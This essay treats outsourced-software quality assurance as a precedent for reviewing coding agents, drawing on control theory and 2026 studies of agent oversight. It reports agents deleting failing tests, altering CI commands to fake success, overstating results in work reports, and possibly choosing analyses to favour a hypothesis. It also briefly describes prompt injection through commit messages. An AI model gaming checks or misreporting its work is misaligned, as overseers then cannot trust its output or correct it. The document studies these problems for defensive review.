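# Quality assurance of outsourced software as a precedent for reviewing the work of coding agents

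## Outsourced software and coding agents: the background

Software outsourcing means paying an outside firm, the vendor, to write or maintain software under contract. The client is the organisation that commissions the software and decides whether to accept it. Clients can rarely watch a vendor's programmers at work, so over several decades they developed methods, known as quality assurance, for judging whether the work was good enough to pay for and use, based on the delivered software and what they knew of the vendor. Since 2025, many people have had to make a similar decision about code from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and change code with little step-by-step direction. Whether the older practices help them depends on how those practices worked and whether the conditions behind them still hold when the supplier is a program.

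### How an outsourcing project runs

Firms have sold programming as a service since at least 1955, when two former IBM employees founded the Computer Usage Company in New York. Governments were early buyers. The System Development Corporation, a contractor, wrote much of the software for SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s. Offshore development, in which people in another, usually cheaper, country do the work, goes back to the 1970s, when Tata Consultancy Services of Mumbai took on work for the American computer maker Burroughs. Offshore development became routine around 2000. Western companies had a lot of old code to repair before the year 2000, Indian firms had the programmers, and data links had become cheap.

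The attraction was lower wages. Troy Hunt's *Offshoring roulette* describes a four- to fivefold difference in hourly rates. Hunt oversaw software architecture in the Asia Pacific region for the drug company Pfizer, and worked with dozens of vendors in India, China and the Philippines on, by his estimate, hundreds of projects. His account is one client's recollection, and he stresses that he has no hard metrics to support it, but it covers the work from the first estimate to maintenance years later.

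A project begins with requirements, a written account of what the software must do. Vendors respond with a proposal that includes an effort estimate and a price. Hunt asked them to price each feature separately, so that Pfizer could drop any that were not worth their cost. Vendors in China in particular instead gave him the number of junior programmers, senior programmers, testers and managers, with a single total, which was of no use to him.

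The two sides then sign a contract that sets the scope, schedule, payment and conditions of acceptance. The vendor bears the cost of overruns under a fixed-price contract, while the client bears it under a time-and-materials contract, in which the client pays for hours worked. Under either contract, the wording of the requirements has financial consequences. Hunt recalls many occasions, mostly in India, when his side thought a feature implied certain things and later learned that the vendor considered them out of scope.

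The vendor develops the software mostly out of the client's sight. A client can prescribe how the vendor works and ask for evidence that it does so (behaviour control), or judge the vendor by what it delivers (outcome control), and many clients do some of both. The people doing the work may change without warning. On one of Hunt's projects, a developer in Mumbai, whom he calls Avni, was doing most of the programming after his team had paid to train her. One day she was gone. The vendor offered a replacement, but the team lost her knowledge of why it had made certain design decisions.

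The vendor delivers the program, usually with its source code and documentation. The client then runs acceptance tests to check whether the software meets the agreed requirements. Some of these may be hidden tests, which the vendor cannot see. The client's engineers may also inspect the code, reading it for defects, or the client may pay for independent verification by a party that did not write the code and does not answer to its author. The client sends the software back for repair if it fails, and otherwise signs it off and pays the balance.

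Maintenance comes next and often lasts much longer than development. It involves repairing faults, adding features and keeping the program running as other systems change. Escaped defects, the faults that get past a check, surface at this stage if they surface at all. Maintenance also exposes code that works but is hard to change. Hunt writes that the costs of such problems can take months or years to appear, long after the people who approved the purchase have counted the savings.

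### What a coding agent hands back

A person gives an agent a task in ordinary language. The agent reads the existing code, edits files, runs the program and its tests, and keeps correcting its work until the tests pass or it gives up. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where a team made it a rule that no human would write any code. Over five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven and directed agents that produced about a million lines. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers slept.

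A coding agent returns a change to the code, usually with tests it wrote and a prose summary of what it did. Its run also produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, commands and edits, though not every team keeps it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes one product, Entire, that saves the transcript, the prompts and the agent's tool calls next to each change.

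The change normally arrives as a pull request, which is a request to review a change and merge it into the main code. Reviewers see a "diff", which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the program with the change and runs the automatic tests. Reviewers comment, ask for corrections and approve the change, and then someone with permission merges it. Treude and Baltes list five roles of the pull request: it groups changes for integration, gives reviewers something to discuss, records the reasons for a change, records who proposed and who approved it, and lets outsiders contribute. In outsourcing terms, each pull request is a small delivery, and the merge is the client's acceptance.

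In GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, Andrea Griffiths sets out a ten-minute routine for reviewing agents' pull requests. The reviewer looks at the size and kind of the change, checks whether it weakens the automated tests, and searches for new code that duplicates old code. The next step, which takes the longest, is to trace one critical path from input to output. The reviewer then checks security boundaries and finally asks for evidence, such as a new test that fails on the old code. The routine works better on small changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which large diffs reduced reviewers' ability to detect defects, and recommends that each pull request address a single concern.

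### Why checking has become scarce

Code review used to keep pace with programming because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls this a happy accident, but agents now write code faster than engineers can read it.

The most detailed figures come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold over their early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers took up much of the difference.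 The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The rate at which developers later undid merged changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but this is a coarse measure and would miss faults that nobody has noticed.

Reviewers with scarce attention do not always skip reviews. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review on public GitHub projects fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 14% by early 2026, about the same as for pull requests by human authors. They warn that some of their comparisons change direction with the definition of a reviewer, for instance if the developer who set the agent its task counts as one. Neither study contradicts the underlying problem that agents can multiply the supply of code, while the speed at which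 people read it has not increased comparably.

### The comparison with offshoring

Several people who write about software have noticed that using coding agents resembles outsourcing software development. The plainest comparison is in Oren Eini's *The GPU Is the New Bangalore* (2026), whose title pairs the chips that run AI models with the Indian city that became a centre of offshore development. Eini started the database RavenDB and has long supervised the programmers who build it.

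Eini recalls that companies in the 2000s sent their requirements to development shops in India, Vietnam or Bangladesh and paid a fraction of Western rates. This saved money, but there were also failures. Distance, time zones and misaligned incentives caused problems even when the developers were smart and hard-working. To get good results, he writes, clients had to specify clearly what they wanted and be good at validating what came back. A request for "a login system" was too vague. Clients had to write a detailed specification, break the work into pieces small enough to review, define acceptance criteria and read the code, because code that only looked right could cause six months of trouble in production.

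Eini holds that the same discipline applies when the supplier is an AI model. Vague prompts produce vague code. Passing tests are not enough, and a reviewer has to understand what the code does and why. Work should come in stages, with a review at each stage, so that mistakes do not compound. He adds that writing code used to be the bottleneck, and that programmers came to understand a problem as they wrote. Now that writing code takes almost no effort, they have to build that understanding deliberately, in the specification and in the review.

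In a companion post, *15+ years of working with coding agents*, Eini draws on his own company rather than on offshoring. Once the team had grown to somewhere between five and ten full-time developers, he could no longer keep track of every line that went into RavenDB. He had to hand over features knowing that the result would differ from what he would have written. He finds working with agents much the same, except that the code comes back in the time it takes to get coffee.

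*We've Seen This Before* traces pull requests and code-review tools to the needs of distributed work, which would mean that agents usually deliver their code through a process that came out of the offshoring years. Some clients have replaced their vendors with agents. LeadDev's *Is "agent-shoring" the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) quotes Patrick Husting, a developer who had hired offshore programmers for 15 years and now gives that work to AI tools.

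### A running example

Suppose a research team commissions a coding agent to write a program that runs an experiment and analyses the results. The program loads the data, runs the trials under several conditions, records the outcomes, computes the statistics and draws the figures. It is 10,000 lines long, and the agent delivers it as 100 pull requests of about 100 lines each. The team, as the client, will publish conclusions that rest on the program's output. It does not know beforehand what the right output is, because that is what the experiment is meant to find out.

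Pull requests of this size are somewhat large but not unusual. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median was 61 lines in April 2026. The commission is also plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and agents designed and ran every experiment, over 800 cumulative hours.

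At ten minutes for each pull request, the time in GitHub's routine, the team would need about 17 hours to go through all 100. It could spend that time once, for an important result, but would find this much harder if it commissioned a program like this every week. The routine also traces only one path through each change.

### Three ways the code can fail the client

An honest mistake is a fault in work that aimed at what the client asked for. It happens when the author misreads the requirement, overlooks a case or slips. The troublesome ones pass the automatic checks. Griffiths warns of code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for example because it miscounts by one at the end of a list or omits a permission check on a path that no test covers. In the research team's program, such a miscount might drop the last trial in every condition, and the figures would still look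 normal.

Cutting a corner means technically passing a check, or saving effort, at the expense of what the client wanted. Hunt never saw a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, in any project his vendors delivered. Many of the developers had not heard of unit tests, and writing extra code would have cost money. Agents can cut corners with less effort. Griffiths reports that when a change fails CI, some agents remove the failing test, skip a step or alter the command so that a failure counts as a success. If missing measurements crash the analysis, the research team's agent might fill them with zeros and report that all tests pass.

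Deliberate harm is code written to work against the client, usually with some attempt to hide it. In 2019 a contract programmer for Siemens in Pennsylvania pleaded guilty to planting code that made his own spreadsheets fail after a certain date, so that the company would call him back to repair them. An agent's harmful aim could come from its training or from an outsider. GitHub's guide describes how an attacker can steer an agent by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as a commit message or a pull request description. In the example, the program might copy the team's data elsewhere or bias the results towards one hypothesis.

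The distinction between honest mistakes, cut corners and deliberate harm matters because a check that catches one may be useless against another. Honest mistakes occur wherever the author's attention lapsed, regardless of where the client will look. An author cuts corners where they expect the check to be weak, and does deliberate harm where they expect no check at all. The client sees only the code and has to infer the author's aim. A missing test in pull request 57 could be an oversight, a way to get past CI or an attempt to hide something worse, and the diff would look the same in each case.

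## What the client can observe

The programmers who build a system know which parts they tested properly, where they guessed at a requirement, and what they skipped when the deadline came close. The client mostly sees the finished code, which does not reveal these things. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. It is central to principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party delegates work to another whose aims may differ from its own and whose behaviour it cannot fully observe. *Workerville* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents in organisations, applies the theory to a user and an AI agent.

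The gap exists inside companies too. *Moving IS Project Control Research into the Digital Era* (Wiener, Mähring and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed 21 published studies of how organisations controlled software projects, and noted which problems the managers were trying to solve. Information asymmetry comes up in five of the eight studies of outsourced projects and in nine of the thirteen studies of internal ones. Often the manager did not know how far the work had got.

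The gap in what clients can observe hurts them even when their vendors are honest, because a programmer may settle a question in passing without realising that the client cared about the answer.

### Two conditions for choosing a control

Most research on controlling software projects goes back to *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979), which starts from a puzzling difference in staffing between two departments of a parts distributor. The purchasing department needed only 22 employees to buy about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse, which only stored and shipped the items, needed about 1,400 people, 150 of them managers. The buyers did not have to know how a manufacturer made a part, since they could compare a few bids and sample the goods. The warehouse had no such easy way to test a worker's performance,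 so foremen had to watch people work.

Ouchi concluded that an organisation can measure either what people do or what results from it. Which it can do depends on whether it can measure the output and whether it understands the process well enough to know which steps will produce the right result. The table below combines these two conditions and includes Ouchi's own examples.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
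|---|---|---|
| Output easy to measure | Outcome or behaviour control (the Apollo moon programme) | Outcome control (a fashion boutique) |
| Output hard to measure | Behaviour control (a tin-can factory) | Control through shared norms (a research laboratory) |

Outcome control suits the boutique because nobody can write down rules for being a good fashion buyer, but the owner can see which buyer's dresses sell at full price. For software, the usual outcome measures are delivery dates, defect counts and acceptance tests.

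Behaviour control suits a tin-can factory, where an observer who sees every machine and worker perform the proper steps can tell that the cans are good without inspecting them. A software client using this method might require a coding standard, a review of every change and a weekly progress meeting. The Apollo programme could have checked either the steps or the result. Because a single failure would have been ruinous, it had hundreds of ground controllers watch every step.

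Neither method works in the research laboratory, because no set of rules leads reliably to a discovery and decades may pass before anyone can tell what a discovery was worth. Ouchi proposes control through shared norms, which he calls clan control. The organisation chooses people who already hold its values, or trains them until they do, and then leaves them largely alone. Hospitals do this with doctors and nurses, whose long training covers integrity as well as skill.

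The table rests on a trade-off between how precisely a client can evaluate the work and how closely the supplier shares its aims. A client can manage with less of one if it has more of the other, but it is in trouble if it has neither. Ouchi also warns against using unreliable measurements, because people then learn to do the narrow range of things that score well.

In software outsourcing, the client may also be unable to watch the vendor's programmers at work, a difficulty the table leaves out. Behaviour control requires both observing the work and knowing how it should be done, so a client with good engineers may know exactly how a careful programmer works and still be unable to use it.

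### What studies of outsourced projects found

Clients tend to begin with outcomes and look at behaviour later. In *Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects*, Choudhury and Sabherwal (2003) traced the controls in five outsourced projects over time. The clients relied mostly on outcome controls, especially at the start, and often had to add more controls once performance problems appeared. One project manager said that daily meetings and close monitoring began when "we realized we were in trouble". When software kept failing its first test, a client's director called the vendor's president to press for better testing. Shared norms played a part in only two of the projects, one where the client and vendor had common goals and one where they dealt with each other so often that they came to share values.

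Five cases are too few to show how common this sequence is. It probably happens because monitoring a vendor takes time and may annoy the vendor, so clients wait until they have a reason to do it. In these projects, the reason was a visible failure.

It is harder to tell whether the controls improve the software. *The Role of Organizational Controls and Boundary Spanning in Software Development Outsourcing* (Gopal and Gosain, 2010) examined 96 projects in the Indian software industry, including the formal controls that vendors placed on their own development teams. Both formal and informal controls significantly affected the outcome. Formal controls worked better when people from the client and vendor exchanged knowledge, which is called boundary spanning. A collaborative culture raised quality but lowered efficiency.

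*Contract Performance in Offshore Systems Development* (Srivastava and Teo, 2012) studied 160 offshore projects by Indian vendors. It found that a specific contract and formal, rule-based supervision of the project, which it calls mechanistic governance, reinforced each other's effects on cost and quality.

Two other studies are less encouraging. *Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects* (Tiwana and Keil, 2009) compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones. Managers attempted more control over the outsourced projects, but control improved performance only in the internal ones. Tiwana and Keil explain this by distinguishing attempted from realised control. A client can demand a monthly progress report, but this gives the client no control without the information and working relationship needed to act on it. *The Amount of Control in Offshore Software Development Projects*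 (Remus and Wiener, 2012) compared several offshore projects in depth. Clients used especially heavy control where the task was complex or the offshore team did much of the work, and lighter formal control where they trusted the vendor. The amount of control was not directly related to success.

Sihag, in *The Effectiveness of Organizational Controls*, calls the wider research on this question equivocal, which seems fair. One reason may be that clients put more controls on difficult projects and tighten them once a project has gone wrong. A control that helped a great deal could therefore look useless in a comparison across projects. The most useful idea in this literature is probably the distinction between attempted and realised control. It fits Gopal and Gosain's result that formal controls worked better when knowledge passed between the firms, and it raises the question of what changes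 when the client has a full record of the work from the start.

### Where a coding agent belongs in the table

Coding agents have no fixed place in Ouchi's table, because how easily a client can measure the output depends on the task. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert et al., 2026) describes an industrial project in which agents helped move a system of more than a million lines from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. The project team could check whether the new code behaved the same way as the old system, which puts the migration in the top row. The research team's experiment belongs mostly in the bottom row, because the researchers can easily measure whether the program runs and how long it takes, but have nothing to compare the main result with.

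The columns are harder to apply, because they concern whether the client knows which steps lead to a good result, and seeing the steps does not provide that knowledge. An agent's client can see far more of the work than a vendor's client could, since the trajectory records the commands and edits in order. But no sequence of commands guarantees a correct program in the way that the proper steps guarantee a tin can, which is the kind of knowledge Ouchi's condition requires. An experienced client does know that certain steps are bad signs, such as deleting a failing test, overwriting the raw data, or reporting a check that the agent never ran. Behaviour control over an agent can rule out such steps, but it cannot certify the rest of the work.

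Behaviour control of coding agents has one advantage over behaviour control of people. Ouchi observed that open surveillance offends employees, who then comply grudgingly and need even more supervision. A client can record every command an agent runs without damaging a working relationship.

The remaining option, shared norms, carries over only in part. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents share some practical problems with human organisations but lack the same social foundations. People check each other's work out of professional identity, accountability and habit, whereas an agent does so because a prompt, a role or a validation rule requires it. AI companies do train their models towards honesty and care, which loosely resembles the training of a nurse. But the client takes no part in that training and can only decide how far to trust the result.

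### Trajectories as evidence

Part of an agent's trajectory is a log of commands, their output and changes to files, recorded as they happen by the software that runs the agent, often called the harness. As long as the agent cannot edit the log, it is good evidence of what the agent did. The rest of the trajectory is text that the model wrote, including its plans and reasons. This text is weaker evidence, because a model can give a sensible reason that had little to do with its decision.

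A client of an outsourcing vendor could at least ask the programmer why they wrote the code the way they did. Once a coding agent's run is over, a new session has only the records of that run, so its answer to the same question may be a guess.

Ullrich and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE propose using trajectories as evidence in quality assurance, alongside the specification, the code and the tests. On several industrial projects, they saw agents simplify things, rely on wrong assumptions or leave placeholders in the code. An agent's own tests may miss a wrong assumption if they rely on it too. Since nobody can review every step of every run, the researchers want to use trajectories to find the decisions that most deserve a person's attention. Possible criteria are how much harm a wrong decision could do, how much of the system the decision affects, how weak the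 evidence for it is, how hard it would be to undo, and how much effort it would take to check.

Suppose the new program in the COBOL migration behaves differently from the old one. The agent may never have looked up the relevant old behaviour, may have looked it up and misread it, or may have understood it and written faulty code. The code alone might not distinguish these cases, but a record of what the agent searched for and received could help. One case calls for better search instructions, and another for a clearer specification or stronger checks.

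Ullrich and colleagues do not test their proposal. They acknowledge that a trajectory does not establish that a decision was justified or that the resulting software is acceptable, and that a sequence of events can suggest a cause without proving it. They also leave open whether trajectories reveal enough beyond the specification, the code and independent tests to justify the effort of reading them. Trajectories may also be showing less of the agent's reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

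There is better evidence on a narrower use of trajectories, checking what an agent reports about its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents with the record of the work before each report. In 162 of them (37%), the record contradicted or did not support at least one claim. At that rate, about 37 of the research team's 100 pull requests would arrive with a misleading summary, although the rate may differ for other agents and tasks.

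An agent can do real work and still report it inaccurately. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, Yang and colleagues classed 69% as overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Another ran a code checker, kept only the output line with the number of files examined, and reported "All clean." In both cases, anyone who checked the record could see the discrepancy.

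Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that the agents themselves had withdrawn. They could not classify 56 of these, about one in seven, because the available records did not show what state the work had been in.

Reading the record also takes time. Suppose each of the research team's 100 pull requests took the agent 50 commands, and a reader needs 20 seconds per command. Reading them all would take about 28 hours, on top of the 17 hours for the code. Another AI model could do much of this reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But because such a detector compares the report with the record, it would not flag a poor method that the agent described accurately.

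### How developers oversee agents

Few developers now make much use of trajectories. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' employer, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent work. One said of its intermediate steps, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?"

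Even after an agent had finished, many of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on other evidence instead of reading the code. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary. They suspect that their interviewees could do without monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. That justification is weaker now that agents run for hours.

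A larger and more recent survey gives a somewhat different picture. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent did. The two figures are compatible because glancing at scrolling text is much less work than going back through a log. The sample was not representative, and people may overstate how closely they watch.

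Wu and colleagues also asked developers about the permission requests agents make before actions such as running a powerful command or reading a sensitive file. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code carefully does not seem to go along with supervising the agent's actions carefully. Supervision can catch problems that code review misses, because an agent may read a password file or send data to an outside service without leaving a trace in the diff. An agent also often works on the client's machines, whereas a vendor's programmer usually worked on the vendor's.

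Other work suggests that developers are shifting their supervision to before the agent starts. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They revised an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, adding a separate stage for waiting. They then examined Reddit discussions and found developers concentrating on planning, handing some of the supervision to other agents, and turning repeated advice into written instructions. In Ouchi's terms, these developers prescribe behaviour in some detail but watch little of it themselves.

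### A plausible result that nobody can check

Suppose the research team's experiment compares two methods, A and B, on 500 trials each. Method A succeeds in 300 trials, or 60%. Method B succeeds in 290, but another 60 time out and record no outcome. The agent's script removes incomplete rows before computing the success rates, as many analysis scripts do. Method B then has 290 successes in 440 trials, or 66%, and the figure shows B ahead. If the team counts timeouts as failures, B's rate is 58% and A is ahead.

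Outcome control helps the team little here. Both 66% and 58% are believable, and the team ran the experiment because it did not know the answer. The script runs without errors, and the agent's tests pass because they are based on the same assumption about incomplete rows. The agent's plan may have read "clean the data, compute success rates, plot the results", and the agent followed it.

The trajectory contains the step, perhaps with a remark about removing incomplete rows, but it is one ordinary command among thousands and does not look like a bad sign. In the projects Choudhury and Sabherwal studied, clients looked more closely after something had visibly failed. Nothing visibly fails here, so the team has to look closely without that warning.

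If it does look, the trajectory can show whether the agent removed the rows before or after seeing a result. The agent may have removed them out of habit, before it computed anything. Or it may have computed 58% first, tried several ways of treating the timeouts, and kept the one that put B ahead. The final script would be identical in both cases, but the order of the commands distinguishes them, even if the agent wrote nothing about its reasons. Knowing which happened would change how much a careful reader trusted the result.

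The case belongs in the research-laboratory cell of Ouchi's table, but the team can move parts of it to other cells. It can have the script print how many trials went in (1,000) and how many reached the final calculation (940), which turns a hidden choice into an output that anyone can measure. It can also specify in advance how the analysis must treat a timeout, and check the code and the trajectory for that step. Both methods depend on somebody having thought about missing outcomes before the agent began.

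## What the client must specify and understand

A client that outsources its programming still has to make some decisions because nobody else can. The research team, for example, has to tell the agent what a timeout means in its experiment, because the agent can't learn this from the data. Companies that moved software work to India found that making such decisions took much more of their staff's time than they had planned.

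### The costs that stayed with the client

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs Between Software Projects Offshored to India*, cite estimates that about half of offshore projects fail to save money, despite lower wages offshore. To find out why, they compared six projects that a large German financial firm had given to Indian vendors, and held 27 interviews with people on both sides. They looked for the client's extra costs, meaning the time, effort and resources it spent beyond its payments to the vendor. The firm had to specify the software and sometimes design it, teach the vendor's staff about its business and existing systems, coordinate the two teams, and check that the vendor's work was going as planned.

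Every project had such costs, and the firm had largely underestimated them. The firm planned for the vendor to do 60% of the work of replacing its current-account system, but according to one manager, the vendor did 30% and the firm did the rest. On a billing system for corporate customers, the project manager needed three more people to coordinate the vendor's staff on site, and put the cost at €600,000. These figures are managers' recollections. The firm kept no record of the hours its own staff worked, so Dibbern and colleagues had to rate each project's extra costs as low, medium or high from the interviews.

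The extra costs were highest where the vendor needed to know the most about the firm. The current-account system had grown over almost 30 years and contained business rules that even the business unit no longer knew. A web portal for market data mostly needed general website-building skills, and its extra costs were low to medium. The extra costs were lowest on a maintenance project that the vendor had staffed with people who already knew the firm's systems.

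The vendors' staff were willing and worked hard, but their software often fell short because they did not understand what the firm needed, so the firm spent more time looking for errors. Little of this extra checking was to guard against cheating. The exception was staffing, where vendors assigned recent graduates and moved trained people to other clients, so the firm had to teach their replacements from the beginning.

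Misunderstandings could also stay hidden. One vendor team worked on a document for a long time before the client saw that it had gone in a completely different direction. On the current-account project, the manager started asking the vendor's staff to explain back what they had just learned. The interviewees attributed the lack of questions to Indian culture, though Dibbern and colleagues acknowledge that their own German background may have biased the analysis.

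Coding agents have an extreme form of the turnover problem, because a new session does not remember the last one. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose coding agent re-read a file of project rules and a list of open tasks at the start of every session. This takes much less time than explaining things in person to each new arrival, as the German firm had to do, but the file leaves out anything that nobody has written down.

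### Why specifications stay incomplete

Clients rarely write down everything they know, and often couldn't if they tried. The manager of one maintenance project at the German firm estimated that 60% of the knowledge about a payment system was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. Consultants had written detailed specifications for that project, but the firm's staff still complained of having to explain the same things repeatedly. Much unspoken knowledge is probably habit. For example, a researcher who has always left practice trials out of the analysis may not realize that this is a rule they need to state.

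Clients and vendors can get better at passing on such knowledge. Poston, Simon and Jain (2010), in *Client Communication Practices in Managing Relationships with Offshore Vendors*, studied a large American company that used three Indian vendors to test its software. Over a year, its project leads' satisfaction with how promptly knowledge passed between the firms rose on a six-point scale from 3.9 to 5.3 for the vendor that had served longest and from 3.0 to 4.3 for the newest. The third vendor had worked for the company since 2002 but also began at 3.0, so years of contact alone had not solved the problem. The researchers chose this client because it was known for successful offshoring, so other clients may have improved less.

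The other obstacle is cost. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs* (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink, 2016) examines 210 software contracts that a large European bank signed with 54 vendors between 2000 and 2003. It distinguishes the costs before signing, such as working out requirements and negotiating, from the costs afterwards, such as monitoring, repairs and renegotiation. More detail at the start can save trouble later, but only up to a point. The number of possible interactions between a program's parts grows much faster than the number of parts, so a complete description of a complex program soon costs more than the trouble it prevents. More detail also does not help if the client does not yet know what it will want.

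Many clients therefore leave some of the detail until later and choose a contract that allows for this. Of the bank's 210 contracts, 128 had a fixed price, 52 were for time and materials, and 30 mixed the two. Benaroch and colleagues measured how extensive each contract was by counting provisions such as milestones, regular meetings and a procedure for changing the requirements. This measure is rough, since a contract can have many provisions and still include little detail about what the software should do. They found that a preference for time-and-materials contracts cancelled out the effect of uncertainty on how extensive the contract was. A bank that pays by the hour can settle the details as it sees partial versions.

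Agents make it even more attractive to leave the detail until later. If a first version takes twenty minutes and costs a few dollars, a client can look at it, notice what is wrong and ask for another. This works well for a web page but badly for the research team's analysis, because the team may not recognise a wrong result. Unlike the bank, the team also risks picking the analysis rules that give the answer it hoped for, perhaps without realising it, if it settles them after seeing several versions of the result. The team therefore needs to write more in advance than most clients of an agent do.

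### Whether agents ask for what is missing

A good supplier asks about gaps in the client's request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can do this, using 100 tasks based on real jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, played by another AI model that has the complete requirements. Once the agent decides it knows enough, it builds the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

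The questions made a very large difference. Li and colleagues ran two of the models under three conditions:

| | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% of tasks passed | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

By asking questions, the agents recovered between half and two-thirds of the performance they lost to the incomplete request. The rest of the loss came from information they did not ask for or did not take in. Even with the full requirements, they failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so a better specification alone would not have prevented every failure. The best of the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks when it could ask questions.

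Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had understood the answers. They divided the tasks into 512 requirement units, each a single thing that the client wanted, and wrote a question about each one. A copy of the agent with the same conversation history answered these questions while the original built the software. The German manager did something similar when he had the vendor's staff explain things back. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86–91% of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong, the code passed only 34–68% of the time. A client could therefore ask an agent to explain the requirements before it writes any code, and treat a wrong explanation as a serious warning. A correct explanation is reassuring but less conclusive, since the code still failed in about one case in ten.

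The test is easier than real work in some ways. The agents were instructed to ask about missing details, and they might ask less without that prompt. The simulated client also had an answer to every question, whereas a real client may never have thought about the matter, or may answer quickly without seeing what depends on it. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when a SWE-Clar agent would already have stopped asking.

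### When the agent has the requirement and still misses it

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent delivers the system the client asked for. In its 25 commissions, the product is itself an AI agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or fixes bugs. For the 20 commissions to create a new product or add features to an existing one, the builder gets a written requirement and two example cases to practise on. The researchers then run the finished product on six further cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out.

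The best builders averaged only 19 points out of 100 when they created a product from scratch and 32 when they added features. Eleven of the new products had scored 90 or more on the practice cases but averaged only 9.9 on the further cases. One builder had simply written the two examples into its code.

Misread requirements are only part of the explanation. The researchers traced 270 runs of the newly created products, and 58% failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the product crashed or timed out. Building a working AI agent is also harder than most programming. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 57% of the SWE-Clar tasks but averaged 14 points on AgentSWE's creation tasks, even though AgentSWE gives partial credit and SWE-Clar does not. The researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra or other more recent models, which may do better.

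However, in eight of ten feature projects by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, feedback during development had named a requirement that the final product still violated. In a smaller experiment on two tasks, scores were about 30 points higher when the builder had two examples than when it had none. Two more examples brought no further gain on one task and a lower score on the other, though with three runs per condition the drop may be due to chance.

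The research team might run into the same problem if it gives its agent two sample data files to practise on. If neither file contains a timeout, the agent could write a program that handles both files perfectly but ignores the written rule about timeouts. The samples should include the awkward cases the rules cover.

### What happens to the client's own understanding

A client also needs to know enough to judge what it receives. On the current-account project, the German firm's business side built its own technical version, although it did not have to, so that it could tell whether the vendor's solution was right.

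In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how using an agent affects this understanding. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it. Some were about what a piece of code was for, or how the game would behave if that code changed. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their game, including a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help.

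The students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. Their quiz scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is a large difference by the usual conventions. When they had to extend the game without the agent, they kept only a slight lead, because they had better code to start from. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the students who had used the agent did worse.

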